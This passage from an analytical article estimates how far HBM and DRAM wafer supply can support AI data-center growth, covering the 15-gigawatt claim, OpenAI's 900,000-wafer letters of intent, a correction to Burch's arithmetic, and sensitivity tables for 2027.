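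Buyers want far more HBM than any of the realistic readings require. TechSpot's *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand* reports that analysts expected supply to meet only about 60 percent of HBM demand by the end of 2027. If that share applied to all of 2027, demand would be about 10 exabytes, twice what the forecast compute would require at BF16. Some of that demand is probably precautionary ordering.

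### Fifteen gigawatts

*DRAM Shortage Will Constrain AI Infrastructure Buildout Through 2027* summarizes a January 2026 post on Martin Alderson's website. The post's main result is that current DRAM supply can support only about 15 gigawatts of AI infrastructure, enough for about 30 million heavy users of AI agents at a million tokens a day each. The argument is that memory, not money, will limit AI companies for the next two years, because new factories take years to build and only one company, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines.

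Supply figures from the previous month give about the same number. In December 2025, TrendForce cited a Commercial Times estimate that global DRAM capacity would be 40 exabytes in 2026. AI would use nearly 20 percent of that, or about 8 exabytes of DDR5-equivalent memory, when each gigabyte of HBM is counted as several gigabytes of ordinary DRAM.

A B300 with its host memory takes about 1,104 gigabytes on this basis at a trade ratio of three, so a 72-chip rack that draws 130 kilowatts takes about 79,500 gigabytes. One gigawatt of these racks takes 0.61 exabytes, so 8 exabytes would equip about 13 gigawatts. The same memory would equip 18 gigawatts of B200s, which have less HBM. Alderson may have used other inputs, but 15 gigawatts is reasonable for one year's supply as people estimated it at the time.

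It is much too low for two years. The next table uses HBM alone, with 130 kilowatts per B300 rack and 200 per Rubin rack.

| HBM output | Exabytes | Gigawatts of B300 racks | Gigawatts of Rubin racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, low estimate | 2.5 | 16 | 24 |
| 2026, working estimate | 4.0 | 25 | 39 |
| 2027, low estimate | 3.8 | 24 | 37 |
| 2027, working estimate | 6.2 | 39 | 60 |

The 15-gigawatt figure matches only the top row, with the low estimate and no Rubins. Even on the low estimates, two years of HBM would equip about 40 gigawatts of B300 racks. These are gigawatts of rack power, so the same memory would support more gigawatts of whole data centers.

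The most important assumption is that memory per kilowatt stays the same. Rubin racks have about a third less HBM per kilowatt than B300 racks, so switching to Rubin raises the limit by about half with no extra memory. A writer in January 2026 could have known Rubin's memory capacity but not how soon Rubins would replace B300s.

Construction plans also suggest a two-year limit above 15 gigawatts. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 podcast interview, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel expected the United States alone to add roughly 20 gigawatts that year. Dean forecasts that AI data centers worldwide will grow from 15 gigawatts in 2025 to 62 in 2027, an increase of 47. On the working estimates, that increase would need 7.5 exabytes of HBM if built with B300 racks or 4.9 with Rubin racks, out of about 10 exabytes produced in the two years.

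The estimate of users is less well supported than the estimate of gigawatts. Thirty million people using a million tokens a day each would use 30 trillion tokens a day, or about 350 million a second. Fifteen gigawatts of B300 racks contain 8.3 million chips, so each chip would produce only about 42 tokens a second.

For comparison, the nineteen B300s in the earlier example can hold a 2-trillion-parameter model and 100 long conversations, and can read their whole memory about 28 times a second. That is 2,800 tokens a second for the group, or about 147 per chip. Also, most of an agent's tokens are repeated input, which takes much less work than new output. But AI companies use much of their capacity for training and research, and demand varies over the day. The 30 million figure could easily be several times too low for chips that only serve agents, and it is a poor guide to how many users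 the whole industry could have.

### 900,000 wafers a month for OpenAI

On October 1, 2025, OpenAI announced partnerships with Samsung and SK Hynix for Stargate, its data center program. The two companies planned to expand production, "targeting 900,000 DRAM wafer starts per month", according to Capital Brief's *Samsung, SK Hynix agree to supply chips for OpenAI's Stargate*. DIGITIMES reported that the letter of intent covered DRAM and HBM and that both makers had confirmed the figure.

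TechCrunch's *OpenAI ropes in Samsung, SK Hynix to source memory chips for Stargate* described the deal as 900,000 memory chips a month, but people disagreed about the unit. If these were single DRAM dies, they would be enough for about 9,400 Rubins a month, at 96 dies each. If they were wafers and all of them went into HBM, they would be enough for about 3.1 million.

A year of production at that rate is 10.8 million wafers. The number of accelerators this supports depends on whether the wafers also have to supply host memory. The table uses 180 to 220 kilowatts for each 72-chip Rubin rack.

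| Use of the 10.8 million wafers | Wafers per million Rubins | Rubins (millions) | Gigawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM only | 290,000 | 37 | 93–114 |
| HBM and host memory, after the reported cut | 405,000 | 27 | 67–81 |
| HBM and host memory, as Nvidia announced | 519,000 | 21 | 52–64 |

Patel's interview provides a check on these figures. Kandek's (2026) notes on it list the wafers needed for one gigawatt of Rubins as about 55,000 at 3 nanometres, 6,000 at 5 nanometres and 170,000 of DRAM. LongPort gives the same numbers from the same interview. DRAM makes up almost three-quarters of the wafers. At 170,000 DRAM wafers per gigawatt, 900,000 wafers a month would equip 5.3 gigawatts a month, or about 64 a year. This agrees with the last row of the table, which is the right comparison because the interview took place before reports that Nvidia had halved the host memory.

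OpenAI's announced data center plans were much smaller. TechCrunch lists more than 10 gigawatts through a deal with Nvidia and a planned total of 7 gigawatts for Stargate. Ten gigawatts of Rubins need about 1.7 million wafers, less than two months of supply at the full rate, or about 35,000 wafers a month if spread over four years. Even if the two plans didn't overlap, 17 gigawatts would need only a little over three months of supply.

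Burch (2026), in *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional?*, an analysis for the investment firm Contrary, also finds a large gap, but the sum contains an error. Burch estimates that 10 gigawatts need 3 million Nvidia boards, each with two B200s and one Grace CPU. Each board takes about half a wafer, 30 percent for the HBM and 20 percent for the host memory. That makes 1.5 million wafers. Burch gets 3 million by multiplying the half wafer by 6 million GPUs instead of 3 million boards, and so concludes that OpenAI needs a little under 30 percent of a year's 10.8 million wafers. The correct share is 14 percent. (The wafer yields used earlier in this reference give 1.45 million wafers for the same boards, so the half wafer per board looks about right.)

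Burch considers whether OpenAI was buying ahead of future needs, or whether it wanted to keep memory away from phones and PCs so that people couldn't run AI models on their own devices. Burch offers no direct evidence for the second explanation, and it is unlikely because the deal was a letter of intent, which doesn't take any wafers off the market.

The plan's date and size are also less certain than the headline figure suggests. Burch notes that a South Korean presidential adviser, Kim Yong-beom, said OpenAI was "seeking to order 900,000 semiconductor wafers in 2029". If he meant 900,000 for the whole year, the wafers would equip about 5 gigawatts, which fits the announced data centers far better. But that reading conflicts with OpenAI's own statement, which gives a monthly rate.

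Making 900,000 wafers a month was certainly out of reach in 2025. According to TrendForce's *OpenAI’s Stargate 900k DRAM Wafers Could Hit 40% of Global Output*, the Korean newspaper MK expected much of the demand to be for HBM. SK Hynix was then making about 160,000 wafers a month, according to EMSNow's *Micron Reveals Three Culprits Behind Memory Crunch*, and the three makers' combined HBM capacity was perhaps 400,000 to 500,000 a month in 2026. Burch puts the total DRAM capacity of Samsung and SK Hynix in February 2026 at 1.3 million wafers a month, so OpenAI would have taken more than two-thirds of it. The widely quoted figure of 40 percent of world output depends on factories the makers had not yet built.

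Many accounts nevertheless treated the plan as a purchase. *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, refers to agreements that OpenAI had reportedly secured. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Locked Up 40% of Global RAM With No Obligation to Buy* points out that the letters did not commit either side to buy or deliver anything. It also reports that in March 2026 Oracle and OpenAI dropped a plan to expand their data center in Abilene, Texas, from 1.2 to 2 gigawatts, after they could not agree on financing and OpenAI repeatedly changed its capacity requirements.

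The 0.8 gigawatts lost in the Abilene decision would have needed about 136,000 wafers, less than five days of supply at 900,000 a month. The Deep Dive takes the decision as a sign that the demand behind the letters was collapsing, and an analyst quoted in the article expected memory prices to ease if OpenAI didn't follow through. Contract prices for ordinary DRAM kept rising through 2026, so other buyers' demand was evidently enough to keep memory scarce.

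OpenAI kept growing, but far more slowly than the rate in the letters. Patel estimated in March that OpenAI and Anthropic each had 2 to 2.5 gigawatts and expected each to have at least 5 by the end of the year. Adding three or four gigawatts takes 510,000 to 680,000 wafers at the Rubin rate, and B300 racks need about as many. OpenAI's 2026 expansion would therefore use less than one month of the supply it had discussed, which was 900,000 wafers a month. So far, that figure is better evidence of OpenAI's ambitions in October 2025 than of how much memory its data centers need.

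### An earlier study that included HBM

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), published before the HBM shortage, examined the limits on training larger models, including electricity and chip production, and counted HBM among the constraints on chip production. It concluded that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ calculations would probably be feasible by 2030. Such a model would exceed GPT-4 in scale by as much as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2.

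If such a run lasted four months and the chips reached 40 percent of their maximum speed, as Dean assumes for training, it would take roughly 48 million H100-equivalents at BF16. That equals 12 million Rubins with 3.4 exabytes of HBM, or 55 percent of the working estimate for HBM output in 2027. At FP8, it would take roughly 2.7 million Rubins with 0.8 exabytes, or 13 percent of the estimate.

Since the study appeared, HBM has replaced packaging as the main bottleneck in chip production, and output has probably more than doubled. Memory supply doesn't rule out a run of this size by 2030, especially at FP8, but at BF16 one developer would need HBM equal to more than half of what the industry is likely to make in 2027.

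### How far the results move

The table tests the assumptions on the AI 2027 forecast for 2027 alone, because that year comes closest to the limit of supply. It starts from 60 million H100-equivalents at BF16, with three Rubins for every B300 and the middle estimates of wafer yield. Each row changes one assumption.

The last column compares the result with about 5.6 million HBM wafers in 2027. This assumes that HBM's share of 1.8 million DRAM wafers a month rises steadily from 22 to 30 percent during the year, in line with DRAMeXchange's forecast.

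| Assumption | HBM (exabytes) | Wafers (millions) | Share of 2027 HBM wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4.7 | 4.6 | 82% |
| FP8 instead of BF16 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 41% |
| All Rubins | 4.3 | 4.3 | 77% |
| All B300s | 6.8 | 6.1 | 108% |
| Rubins with 192 GB | 3.5 | 3.4 | 61% |
| Rubins with 512 GB | 7.5 | 7.4 | 131% |
| Best wafer yield | 4.7 | 3.1 | 55% |
| Worst wafer yield | 4.7 | 6.9 | 123% |
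| 5 percent packaging losses | 5.0 | 4.9 | 86% |

The 512-gigabyte row represents Nvidia's original plan for Rubin Ultra, which had 1 terabyte of memory for twice as many logic dies as Rubin has. At that level, the forecast would need more wafers than the makers are likely to devote to HBM. At 192 gigabytes, one of the capacities Nvidia has reportedly tested, the forecast would fit easily within the likely wafer supply.

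Among the likely changes, precision has the largest effect on the amount of HBM. It only changes how many chips a given number of H100-equivalents represents, so factories don't have to make anything different. Chip mix and precision also interact. Replacing every B300 with Rubins lowers the requirement from 6.8 to 4.3 exabytes at BF16, and with Rubins at FP8 the requirement is 2.0 exabytes.

Wafer yield differs from the other assumptions because it also affects supply. If yields are poor, making the chips takes more wafers, and memory makers get less HBM from the wafers they have. An estimate of HBM output in exabytes already accounts for wafer yield, so a forecaster who has one shouldn't adjust for yield again.

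The effects of these assumptions can also compound. Sixty million H100-equivalents would take about 0.9 million wafers if all the chips were Rubins with 192 gigabytes, counted at FP8 and made with the best yield, but 8.5 million if they were all B300s made with the worst yield.
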